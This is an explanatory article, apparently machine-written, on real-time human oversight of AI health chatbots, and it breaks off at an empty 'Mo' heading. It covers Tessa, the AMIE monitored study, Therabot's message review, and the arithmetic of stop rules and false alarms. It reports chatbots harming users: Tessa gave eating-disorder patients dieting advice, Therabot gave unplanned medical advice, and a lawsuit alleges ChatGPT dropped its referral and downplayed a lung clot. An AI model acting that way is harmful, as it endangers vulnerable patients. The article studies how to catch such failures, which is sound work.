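# Real-time human oversight of AI health interventions

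## What it means to watch an AI health intervention as it runs

An AI health intervention is care in which an AI system's output reaches a patient or changes what a clinician does for one. Examples include a chatbot that coaches someone between therapy sessions and hospital software that sends a nurse to a bedside. A human monitor's job is to watch such a system for harm while patients are using it. The job title varies between programmes, and the monitor may have other work, as when a patient's own therapist receives the alerts. Developers test these systems before release, but patients then ask questions that nobody tested. The monitor has to judge whether something on the screen is harming a particular patient, and someone also has to judge whether the intervention as a whole still does enough good to justify its risks.

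### A conversation with Tessa

In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a San Diego consultant with a long history of eating disorders, tried a chatbot called Tessa. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, was promoting Tessa while it closed its human helpline. Maxwell asked how the chatbot supported people with eating disorders. By her account in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the first reply mentioned "healthy eating habits", and when she asked for more, she got advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell granted that this might sound harmless to most people, but said that for someone with an eating disorder, the focus on losing weight feeds the illness.

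People had several chances to catch this. The first came in 2022, when Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let the chatbot compose new answers. The researchers who built Tessa had tested a rule-based version, which could send only replies that someone had written beforehand, so a human had in effect approved every sentence in advance. No one approved the new answers this way. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass never told the charity about the change. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered it.

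There were also warnings. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from the head of another eating disorder charity, whom Tessa had told to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit, and the wording quickly disappeared. Rauws recalled another incident in early 2023, when NEDA itself reported an answer outside its guidelines. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. In a statement published in The Washington Times (2023), she said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen that kind of reply before. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Rauws is right, NEDA had already seen an example of the problem months before Maxwell typed her question.

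It was the user, Maxwell, who noticed the problem. Maxwell posted about the chat on social media and sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

Detection delay is the time between a harmful output or event and the moment a person able to act learns of it. The delay was short in Maxwell's case only because she knew the field well enough to recognise the advice as dangerous and was willing to complain in public. A user who simply followed the diet would have alerted no one. An escalation path is the fixed order in which a concern passes from the person or system that detects it to someone with the power to act, and a social media post is a poor substitute for one. A fallback is the safe procedure, fixed in advance, that takes over when an AI system fails or someone suspends it. NEDA had trouble with this too, since Tessa was due to replace the helpline's staff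 on June 1, and Fortune (2023) reported that it was unclear who would now answer.

### Before, during and after

Forms of oversight differ most in when the human acts. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review each AI output before it takes effect, so the errors they catch don't reach the patient. For example, a doctor might correct an AI-drafted reply to a patient before sending it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve outputs before they are used.

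*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer who changes almost nothing may be reading excellent drafts or may hardly be reading. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, and experiments have measured how often reviewers do this. When a reviewer does disagree with the AI, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. The paper cites a study of AI models that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human staff turned out to be human mistakes.

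Prior approval is hard to arrange in a live conversation, where the patient expects an answer within seconds. The usual alternative is human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the AI acts without prior approval while a person supervises and can step in. Sometimes that person watches every conversation live, as a physician did for all 100 conversations in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* proposes a cheaper version with trained volunteers. The system would send each turn of the conversation to a volunteer as it happens, the volunteer would decide whether the patient may continue, and the system would close whenever no volunteer was available.

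Other programmes use software to monitor the intervention and bring in a human when it detects a problem. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot whose conversations a second language model reads in parallel. On a serious signal, the system pauses the chat, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist. The pause can be nearly instant, but detection delay should be measured until the therapist reads the notice, and records often omit that interval. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) reports a study of AI psychiatric interviewers with ethics approval from the University of Tehran. The interviewers had instructions to stop at signs of acute danger, display a fixed message pointing to human or emergency help, and log the event for human review. The logs include the referral messages and the flags awaiting review, but no response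 times or evidence that a clinician completed the follow-up.

Poursoltan and colleagues use "human-on-the-loop" more narrowly, for staff who review selected actions shortly after the AI has taken them. They judge this arrangement by whether staff find an error while they can still correct it, which depends on the kind of error. A nurse can phone the next morning to correct a mistaken appointment, but may be too late if a chatbot said the wrong thing to a suicidal patient at midnight.

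In retrospective review, a person checks AI outputs after they have taken effect, and the reading schedule determines the delay. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study of a mental health chatbot at the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers read transcripts twice a week. The developers of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, read transcripts monthly while they were still refining its rule-based version. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports an exchange they found. Tessa had asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one wrote that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The stock reply called it "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident in her skin.

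Seven reviewers divided up more than 150,000 lines over six months, brought the problem lines to the group and rewrote the script, mostly by replacing cheerful praise with neutral wording. Afterward, 26,305 user comments revealed only a few minor errors. The changes helped later users, but the woman who had written about her bones may have waited up to a month for anyone to see the exchange. The reviewers spent at most 60 hours reading in total, or about a second and a half per line.

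A person can also watch pooled data without looking at any conversation as it happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone studies behaviour over many cases to retrain or redesign the system. It adds a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. The coaching programme also needed systemic oversight, because its live safety layer could not show whether the system was working as intended over thousands of conversations. For example, if a chatbot gave slightly worse advice to people writing in a second language, every transcript might pass review, and the pattern would appear only in the pooled data.

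Some harms develop over several conversations. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a lawsuit in which a user alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, then in later conversations dropped that advice, offered diagnoses and drug regimens, and played down what proved to be a near-fatal clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, a monitor who saw one session at a time could have missed the change in ChatGPT's advice.

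### The committee that watches a trial

Medicine already uses an independent committee, called a data and safety monitoring board, to review a trial's pooled data as they accumulate and recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), calls it a data monitoring committee. The trial's sponsor sets up the board but does not control it, according to *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. UCLA's *Data & Safety Monitoring for Clinical Trials* lists the usual members as specialists in the disease, statisticians and lay representatives, with a majority from outside the institution running the study.

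In a blinded trial, only the board sees the results split by treatment group. It needs this split to interpret adverse events, because an adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. Suppose a trial gives 200 patients an AI therapy coach and 200 the usual care, and six patients in the coach group enter hospital after harming themselves. Those six admissions mean little without a comparison. The coach may be protecting people if the usual-care group had twelve, but the board has reason for alarm if that group had only one.

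The board then weighs the harm against the benefit. King & Spalding, another law firm, reads the FDA's draft as a shift towards this view, since the agency now advises boards to judge safety data in the context of efficacy. The European regulator's guideline, quoted in Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, also supports showing the board efficacy results. A board may therefore see a risk serious enough for the sponsor to report to the FDA and still recommend that the trial continue, because, as FDA Law Blog notes, the threshold for stopping can be higher than the threshold for reporting. No formula sets how much harm a given benefit can justify, but if the coach in the imaginary trial relieved severe depression in sixty more patients than usual care did, the board might accept one or two extra admissions and ask for closer follow-up.

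None of this helps the patient who is typing now. A board at UCLA's cancer centre meets monthly, while a chat like Maxwell's is over in minutes. Reporting events between meetings is faster, but still too slow for such a chat. The protocol of *An intervention study on the secondary prevention medication adherence*, a trial of an AI platform for stroke patients, gives staff 24 hours to report an adverse event to the study leader. A board also sees only what someone has recorded. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, research assistants looked for adverse events at follow-up assessments after the consultation. If a patient reads a harmful message and tells no one, the harm may never be recorded.

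### When to pause

A stop criterion is a condition, written down in advance, that requires a monitor to interrupt a session or a programme to pause. The criterion for a session might be any mention of a suicide plan. A programme can be paused after a set number of harms, and choosing that number takes some arithmetic.

Say a programme tolerates serious harm in 1% of patients, and two of its first 20 patients come to serious harm. This could be bad luck. To see how bad, assume that the true rate is exactly 1% and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. Then the chances for 20 patients are:

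- no harm: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818
- exactly one harm: 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 0.165
- two or more harms: 1 − 0.818 − 0.165 ≈ 0.017

If a programme met its own standard of a 1% harm rate, it would produce two or more harms in its first 20 patients about 1.7% of the time. That is rare enough to justify a pause while clinicians study the two cases, though it does not prove that the programme is unsafe. The 1.7% is the chance of seeing such a result if the harm rate is 1%, not the probability that the programme is safe. The rule for pausing should be written down beforehand because, once harms have occurred, it is easy to explain each one away, for example by saying that the first patient was already very ill and the second ignored the instructions.

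Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the programme applies the same rule to each new group of 20 until it has treated 200 patients. Each check has a 1.7% chance of a false alarm, so an acceptable programme has a 1 − 0.983^10, or about 16%, chance of being paused at least once over ten checks. Keeping a running total and pausing at the second harm makes a false alarm even more likely. A programme with a true harm rate of 1% has a 26% chance of reaching two harms by its hundredth patient.

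So repeated checks need a stricter threshold each time. If the rule requires three harms in a group of 20, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.1% per check and 1% over all ten. Trial statisticians use a more refined version of this method and fix the schedule of checks in advance, so that nobody can keep checking until they get the result they want. According to UCLA's checklist, a monitoring plan should include both stopping rules and a plan for interim analyses.

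Requiring more harms before a rule triggers delays the response to a real problem, which exposes more patients to harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 5%, five times what the programme tolerates, the two-harm rule would have only a 26% chance of triggering in the first 20 patients, and the three-harm rule a 7.5% chance. With small groups, no threshold can both avoid frequent false alarms and detect harm quickly, which is a good reason to have somebody read each serious case as it arrives instead of waiting for the count.

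### Rare crises and false alarms

When software screens conversations first, the human monitor spends the day reviewing alerts, and most of them may be false even if the software is good. For example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations involve a real crisis, and that the software flags 90% of the real crises (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). The monitor would then receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 would be real crises and about 100 would be false.

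| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

There are many false alarms because there are so many ordinary conversations, and 1% of 9,990 is about 100. The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. If each alert takes a ten-minute phone call, the monitor spends about 18 hours on the phone, only an hour and a half of it with people in crisis. By the fiftieth call, the monitor would very likely expect the next alert to be false.

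Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. A detector that never raised an alert would be right in 99.9% of these conversations, making it more accurate than the real one.

The positive predictive value also depends on the setting as much as on the detector. In a clinic where 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis, the same software raises 189 alerts, of which 90, or nearly half, are real. A hospital can estimate its own figure through what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the system runs in the background and logs its outputs but nobody acts on them. Staff then learn how many alerts to expect before any patient depends on the system.

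The missed crisis is harder to deal with because nothing prompts anyone to review it. It is one of 9,891 unflagged conversations, and a reviewer who read 500 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Few alerts are therefore weak evidence of safety. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* cautions against interpreting few safety flags as clinical safety. Despite its twice-weekly reading, the Charité team did not formally measure how often its safeguards missed a risk or raised a false alarm.

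### Four conditions for a monitor who can help

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In a Lancet viewpoint summarized in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop review in health care provides more reassurance than protection, partly because clinicians have no real chance to question the algorithm's output.

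A 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen is more constructive, setting out four conditions that must hold for a clinician's involvement to protect patients. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician must know the system, have time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, gives the more formal names as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. The comment presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it does not establish how much each condition contributes. But an outsider can ask whether any programme meets each condition, and Tessa's history suggests that these are the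 right questions.

A monitor's knowledge of the system affects which problems they look for. NEDA, by its own account, thought its chatbot could only repeat approved sentences, so it had no reason to look for invented ones. Clinical knowledge matters too, because a reviewer with no training in eating disorders could have read Maxwell's transcript and found nothing wrong.

Monitors differ in how much time they have for each output. A physician who follows one conversation from start to finish can think about it. Tessa's early reviewers had a second and a half per line. Someone with 109 alerts to clear has to ration attention as well as time, which is presumably what "cognitive space" refers to.

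Oversight depends partly on whether the monitor may overrule the AI and whether everyone involved knows it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to override a recommendation or reverse a decision, and that they document the review. Chan's team had that power, since its members could rewrite Tessa's replies without waiting for the company. By 2023, if Thompson's account is right, the company was changing Tessa without asking the charity whose name was on it.

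Oversight also depends on whether the monitor can act in time. A reviewer who reads a transcript three weeks late may have the authority to stop the conversation, but too late to use it. A monitor who sees a suicidal message but has no name or telephone number for the person who wrote it can do little except end the chat. The volunteer scheme for depression tries to address this before the first session by having the patient supply contact details for a relative, friend or clinician whom the system can bring in.

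## The AMIE study, in which a physician watched every conversation live

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Google first tested it on actors playing patients. Real patients used it in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred people who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and a physician watched each conversation from beginning to end.

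Urgent care here means a prompt appointment for a new complaint. The clinic's triage staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose language model, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. It took the patient's history, summarized it for the patient to correct, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

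AMIE also drafted a plan of tests and treatment for each patient, but the researchers showed these plans to neither the patient nor the doctor. Physicians later graded them alongside the human doctors' plans without being told which were which. They marked two of AMIE's 98 plans as unfavourable on safety and none of the doctors', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, withholding AMIE's plans removed the risk without relying on anyone to spot it on a screen.

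### How the monitoring worked

Each patient joined a secure video call from a laptop or desktop computer and shared their screen with a monitor, one of seven board-certified internists from the hospital. The monitor's camera and microphone were off once the chat began, so patients could not see the physician but knew that one was there. The monitor read AMIE's messages at the same time as the patient, so any problem the monitor recognised was detected within seconds.

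The monitors' safety training covered four stop criteria and a plan for responding to each. They had to interrupt the chat if:

- they had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI
- they saw potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient asked to end the session.

A request to end the session is easy to recognise, but "potential for clinical harm" is open to wide interpretation. The researchers deliberately kept the criteria broad so that many situations would qualify, which is sensible in a first study, when nobody knows how the system will fail. As a result, the number of stops depends heavily on what each physician considered harmful.

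As soon as the chat ended, the monitor debriefed the patient on the same call, addressing concerns and correcting any mistakes, including statements AMIE had made up. The monitor then filled in a short survey on whether they had interrupted the chat and why. The monitors returned all of these surveys.

Each patient's appointment was with a different doctor from the one who had monitored the chat, and that doctor was supposed to read the transcript first. This second check was less dependable. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. An error that the monitor missed or allowed could therefore have reached the appointment without a second physician seeing it.

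The researchers also planned a safety pause after the first ten patients. They stopped recruiting until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They then resumed without changing the protocol. A planned pause is useful because it happens whether or not anything has gone wrong, so somebody reads the conversations that raised no alarm. But a review of ten conversations can easily miss a rare fault. A fault that affects one conversation in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once among ten, while a fault that affects one in twenty has only a 40% chance.

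### No stops and three remarks

Of the 114 patients who began the chat, 100 completed it. Seven dropped out because of departures from the protocol or technical trouble on their side, and five because the system failed. The other two conversations ended when it emerged that one patient wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, both of which the study excluded. Their charts had listed different reasons for the visit. A clinic that uses a chatbot only for certain complaints should expect some patients to bring others.

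No monitor stopped a conversation under the four criteria, but three times a monitor spoke to the patient about something in the chat, either during it or as it ended. One asked more about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and the patient turned out not to have one. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had given a future date for a past operation.

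The study has since appeared in The Lancet, as Schaekermann announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which summarizes the Lancet version, reports that monitors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The two versions of the study may count corrections differently. Three remarks in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, and six with about 2% to 13%.

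These remarks are more informative than the absence of stops. The date was a minor slip, but the other two concerned emergencies, where a bad history does the most harm. In each, a physician thought the conversation had left something important unsettled. Whether that counts as "potential for clinical harm" is debatable. The trial's registration, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, lists the outcome as "chat terminations" but defines it as the number of times the monitor interrupted over a safety concern. A monitor who breaks in to ask about emergency symptoms and then lets the chat continue has interrupted it without terminating it.

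The debrief probably also kept the number of stops down, because a physician who knows they can correct an error in ten minutes has less reason to interrupt the conversation. That is a good way to protect patients, but it means the count of zero stops applies to AMIE combined with a physician who spoke to every patient afterwards, and a clinic that removed the monitoring physician would lose the debrief too.

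### The rule of three

Suppose that a fixed share of conversations like these deserve a stop, and that the monitor stops every one of them. Even then, 100 conversations might pass without a stop by luck:

| True share that deserve a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A system that needed stopping once in every 100 conversations would produce a record as clean as AMIE's more than a third of the time. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of a clean record falls to about one in 20, the conventional statistical cutoff for ruling out a rate. A shortcut for finding this limit is the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

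The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the true rate. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is 3% for 100 conversations, and counting all 114 patients who began lowers it only to 2.6%.

The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But the clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 conversations that a physician should have stopped. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop.

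The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study, and it is much higher for any small group among them. Three of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment had diagnoses in the category of chest pain and palpitations. The shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%, so the study provides almost no evidence about how often a physician would need to stop AMIE with such patients.

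The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how AMIE handles emergencies with real patients. Triage staff had screened out emergencies, and none of the participants went on to emergency care. The study also excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. These exclusions were reasonable precautions, but they removed many of the patients for whom a monitor would be most likely to use the stop criteria, especially the one on self-harm.

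Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which the researchers think probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found on the internet. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe, and some patients would surely make them at home with nobody on the call.

### Whether the monitors would have noticed

This arithmetic assumes that the monitors would have stopped every conversation that needed stopping. If they would have stopped only half, the upper limit doubles to about 6%. The study cannot show which figure is closer, because it measured safety by the monitors' judgement. A conversation containing an error that the monitor missed would have counted as safe.

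A second physician could have tested this by reading each transcript against the same four criteria, without knowing what the monitor had decided. Instead, three physicians graded each conversation afterwards on scales designed to assess clinical skills and communication. They gave 96 of the 98 conversations the top mark for protecting the patient's welfare, but found a few gaps, including inadequate questions about past illnesses in two cases. The marks are somewhat reassuring, but because of what the scales were designed to assess, we can't tell from them how many stops the monitors missed.

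The graders were also not independent in the way that a trial's data and safety monitoring board is. They co-authored the paper, and some had served as monitors, though nobody graded a conversation they had watched. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. None of this suggests that anyone ignored a danger, but where "potential for clinical harm" is a matter of opinion, it would be better for someone with no stake in the result to judge it.

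Some of AMIE's errors were impossible for any monitor to catch during the conversation. Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers reviewed the patients' charts to establish the final diagnoses. In 88 of 98 cases, AMIE's list had included the right diagnosis or something very close to it. The other ten patients had read a list without it, and a physician watching the chat had no way of knowing, since the examination and tests that settled the diagnosis often came later. AMIE's internal confidence would not have helped either, because it rose during the conversation whether or not AMIE was approaching the right diagnosis.

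A misleading list could do harm by persuading someone to skip the appointment. A live monitor sees the patient only during the call, so it was worth checking what happened to the two patients who missed their appointments. One did not attend because the symptoms had gone, and the other because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of her telehealth visit and state law did not allow the visit from there. Their charts showed that both later saw their doctors and came to no harm.

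*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* nevertheless concludes that this use of AMIE is "safe and feasible". The evidence for "feasible" is good, but "safe" needs the qualification that a physician was watching and the riskiest patients were excluded. Such qualifications are often left out when others cite a result. The supplement to a later AMIE paper in Nature, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, describes the Boston study as showing that AMIE could take histories "in a safe manner". It mentions that the conversations were monitored and that none were stopped, but it doesn't mention the exclusions.

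### A different model after 50 conversations

Halfway through the study, AMIE's replies became slow because the research system was short of computing power. After 50 encounters, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers expected the switch to reduce performance only slightly.

They may well have been right, but the safety record now covers two systems with about 50 conversations each. By the rule of three, the upper limit for either one alone is 6%. Combining them to get 3% is legitimate if the two models are equally safe, but 50 conversations with each model without a stop are too few to confirm that. The average could be under 3% even if Flash were considerably worse than Pro.

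The staff who read the transcripts during the safety pause, after the first ten patients, saw only Pro's conversations. The researchers report no second pause after the switch to Flash. Pausing again for a full review after Flash's first ten patients would have taken little effort, and this seems a good rule for any programme that changes its model.

The monitors made the omission much less dangerous. Nobody was watching Tessa's conversations when its developer let the chatbot compose its own answers. In Boston, a physician still read every message from the new model and would have had a chance to catch a serious new fault the first time it appeared.

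### The cost of one physician per conversation

Five of the seven monitors agreed to interviews after the study. Their main complaint was about getting patients connected. Patients had to log in with a special username and password, then grant permission for the microphone and screen sharing, and some needed a physician to talk them through it. After that, the monitors mostly just observed. They found AMIE thorough and good at steering rambling patients back to the important details, and its reading of the case generally matched their own. They judged it to be at about the level of a resident, a doctor still in training.

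The monitors also had hypothetical worries. AMIE might misjudge an urgent case, encourage someone's health anxiety, or produce too long a list of diagnoses for a complicated patient. Patients and doctors might rely on it too much, or fix on its first suggestion. The study's selection of patients made several of these problems less likely, so the monitors had little chance to find out whether their worries were justified.

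The video set-up also affected who could take part. Roughly 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of trouble with their devices. The set-up excluded more people than that, because sharing a screen required a laptop or desktop and the recruiters had already turned away people who had only a phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants reported being 50 or older. The monitors noticed that older patients' chats took longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more medicines and illnesses to describe. A long and complicated history gives a chatbot more to get wrong, so the safety arrangement probably left the study with patients who were easier to interview than the clinic's usual ones.

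Live monitoring also takes physicians' time. If each conversation took half an hour of the monitoring physician's time, including set-up and debrief, the 100 conversations in Boston would have needed about 50 hours, which is manageable for a research project. The 3,000 conversations needed to bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000 would take 1,500 hours, or most of a physician's working year. Google Research's *SymptomAI*, another study of AI symptom interviews, had 13,917 participants. Having a physician watch one conversation per participant would have taken nearly 7,000 hours.

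The arrangement would defeat its own purpose in routine care. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, but that help would have to justify half an hour of another doctor's time, and that doctor could take the history instead. The monitoring also might not stay as good, since people tend to lose attention when they watch for long periods and little happens.

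In a first study, though, the expense was justified. AMIE was presenting possible diagnoses directly to patients, and its earlier tests with actors could not show how it would behave with people who were ill, anxious or confused. A physician can recognise a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Software that screened for self-harm would not have flagged a muddled surgery date or vague advice about when to go to the emergency room. In the trials of two other chatbots, Therabot and Mo, staff read messages after the patient had received them, whereas AMIE's monitors could step in before the patient acted on what AMIE had said.

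Live monitoring also provides evidence for deciding whether to reduce it. The physician's remarks and corrections deserve at least as much attention as the stops, because they are more frequent and show what the physician was needed for, whereas a count of zero stops doesn't show the developers what to improve. If later monitors kept having to explain when to seek emergency care, the developers could make AMIE explain it in every conversation, then check whether the monitors still had to.

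### The follow-up trial

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) compares AMIE's monitors to the doctors who supervise trainees. It calls live monitoring "one paradigm" for keeping patients safe and points to an alternative that Google has tried with actors. In that version, AMIE takes the history but gives the patient no diagnosis or advice. It sends its suggestions to a physician, who later reviews them and decides what to tell the patient.

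This arrangement keeps a human in the loop for the advice and frees the physician from sitting through the interview, but nobody is watching while the patient types. If a patient mentions crushing chest pain in the third message, the software needs to react at once. The Boston study did not test this situation.

The follow-up is a randomised trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced it in February 2026, subject to ethics approval, and by June Google reported that the trial had launched. It will recruit consenting patients from across the United States and compare the AI with standard clinical practice. The Boston study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a nurse taking the same histories would have needed more or less correction than AMIE.

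The announcement does not specify who will watch the conversations, whether they will do so live, or what they will be allowed to stop. In a seven-week pilot separate from the Google trial, Included Health gave its own assistant to half of its patient population, and its staff manually reviewed every clinical interaction each day. With daily review, a patient could act on a wrong answer for most of a day before anyone read it, while AMIE's patients in Boston could hear the correction before the call ended.

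## Trials in which staff read the chatbot's messages

Each AMIE conversation took place in one sitting, so a physician could watch all of it. A therapy chatbot is harder to watch because people use it for weeks and at any hour. Researchers at Dartmouth College faced this problem when they tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and habits that keep a disorder going. They published the trial in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025, and Dartmouth called it the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies.

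The team used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot immediately and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The first group received daily prompts to chat for four weeks, then kept access without prompts for four more. A summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health (C4TBH) reports that 95% of this group used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 messages. Including Therabot's replies, staff had perhaps 52,000 to read.

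After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. A fall of five points is considered clinically meaningful. But John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, warned that a waiting list is a weak comparison because ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might also have helped.

### Before or after sending

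Torous made that point in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*. The article also reported that a human reviewed every Therabot message before it went out. If so, this would have been a human-in-the-loop trial.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews a trial in which trained staff checked the chatbot's replies "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. Staff did not approve the replies before they were sent.

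Nick Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who led the project, gives a matching account in Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025). For the first half of the trial he read every message to and from Therabot, usually within about an hour, and lost a good deal of sleep over it. Other team members also read messages. Jacobson was checking messages that participants had already read, though the podcast's host called him the "human in the loop". If he had needed to approve each message before it was sent, at that pace Therabot would have been useless to participants who wrote to it in the middle of the night because they couldn't sleep.

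The one-hour figure is Jacobson's recollection, not a measured response time, and it covers only the first half. Messages about suicide or self-harm were supposed to reach staff sooner. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that software rated the risk in each conversation and paged the team when it detected a possible crisis.

### Why staff contacted participants

Staff intervened 15 times over a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written.

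In a crisis, the app flashed a red button that connected directly to the emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant, while Therabot kept replying. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, that he would rather people kept using something they were already willing to use, since some refuse any other help and don't answer the team's calls. The risk is that, until a clinician gets through, a person in danger is reading replies that nobody has checked. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that the team had to be equipped to intervene "possibly right away".

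Therabot's developers had spent two years trying to provoke it into harmful replies and writing new training material whenever they succeeded. They found, for example, that early versions would help a user lose weight without asking whether that was safe, a fault Tessa also had. But they did not expect participants to describe the symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and ask how to treat it, and Therabot gave them advice. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team had not wanted Therabot to give medical advice. Staff found these conversations because they were reading every message, and they contacted everyone concerned to recommend seeing a physician.

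The 28 interventions amount to about one for every 940 messages that participants sent, but about one for every four people with access to Therabot, though some people may have needed more than one. At the same rates, staff at a service with 10,000 users would have to read about 5 million messages and intervene about 2,600 times over eight weeks.

Jacobson accepts that reading every message is unsustainable. In later trials and routine use, he plans to reduce oversight by having software flag the messages that a person should see. A service with hundreds of thousands of conversations would have little alternative. But software can flag only the problems that somebody has anticipated, and this team had not anticipated medical questions despite years of preparation. Reading every message for a period is a good way to find out what the software should flag. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized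 for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that systems like Therabot can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

### Fifteen minutes with Mo

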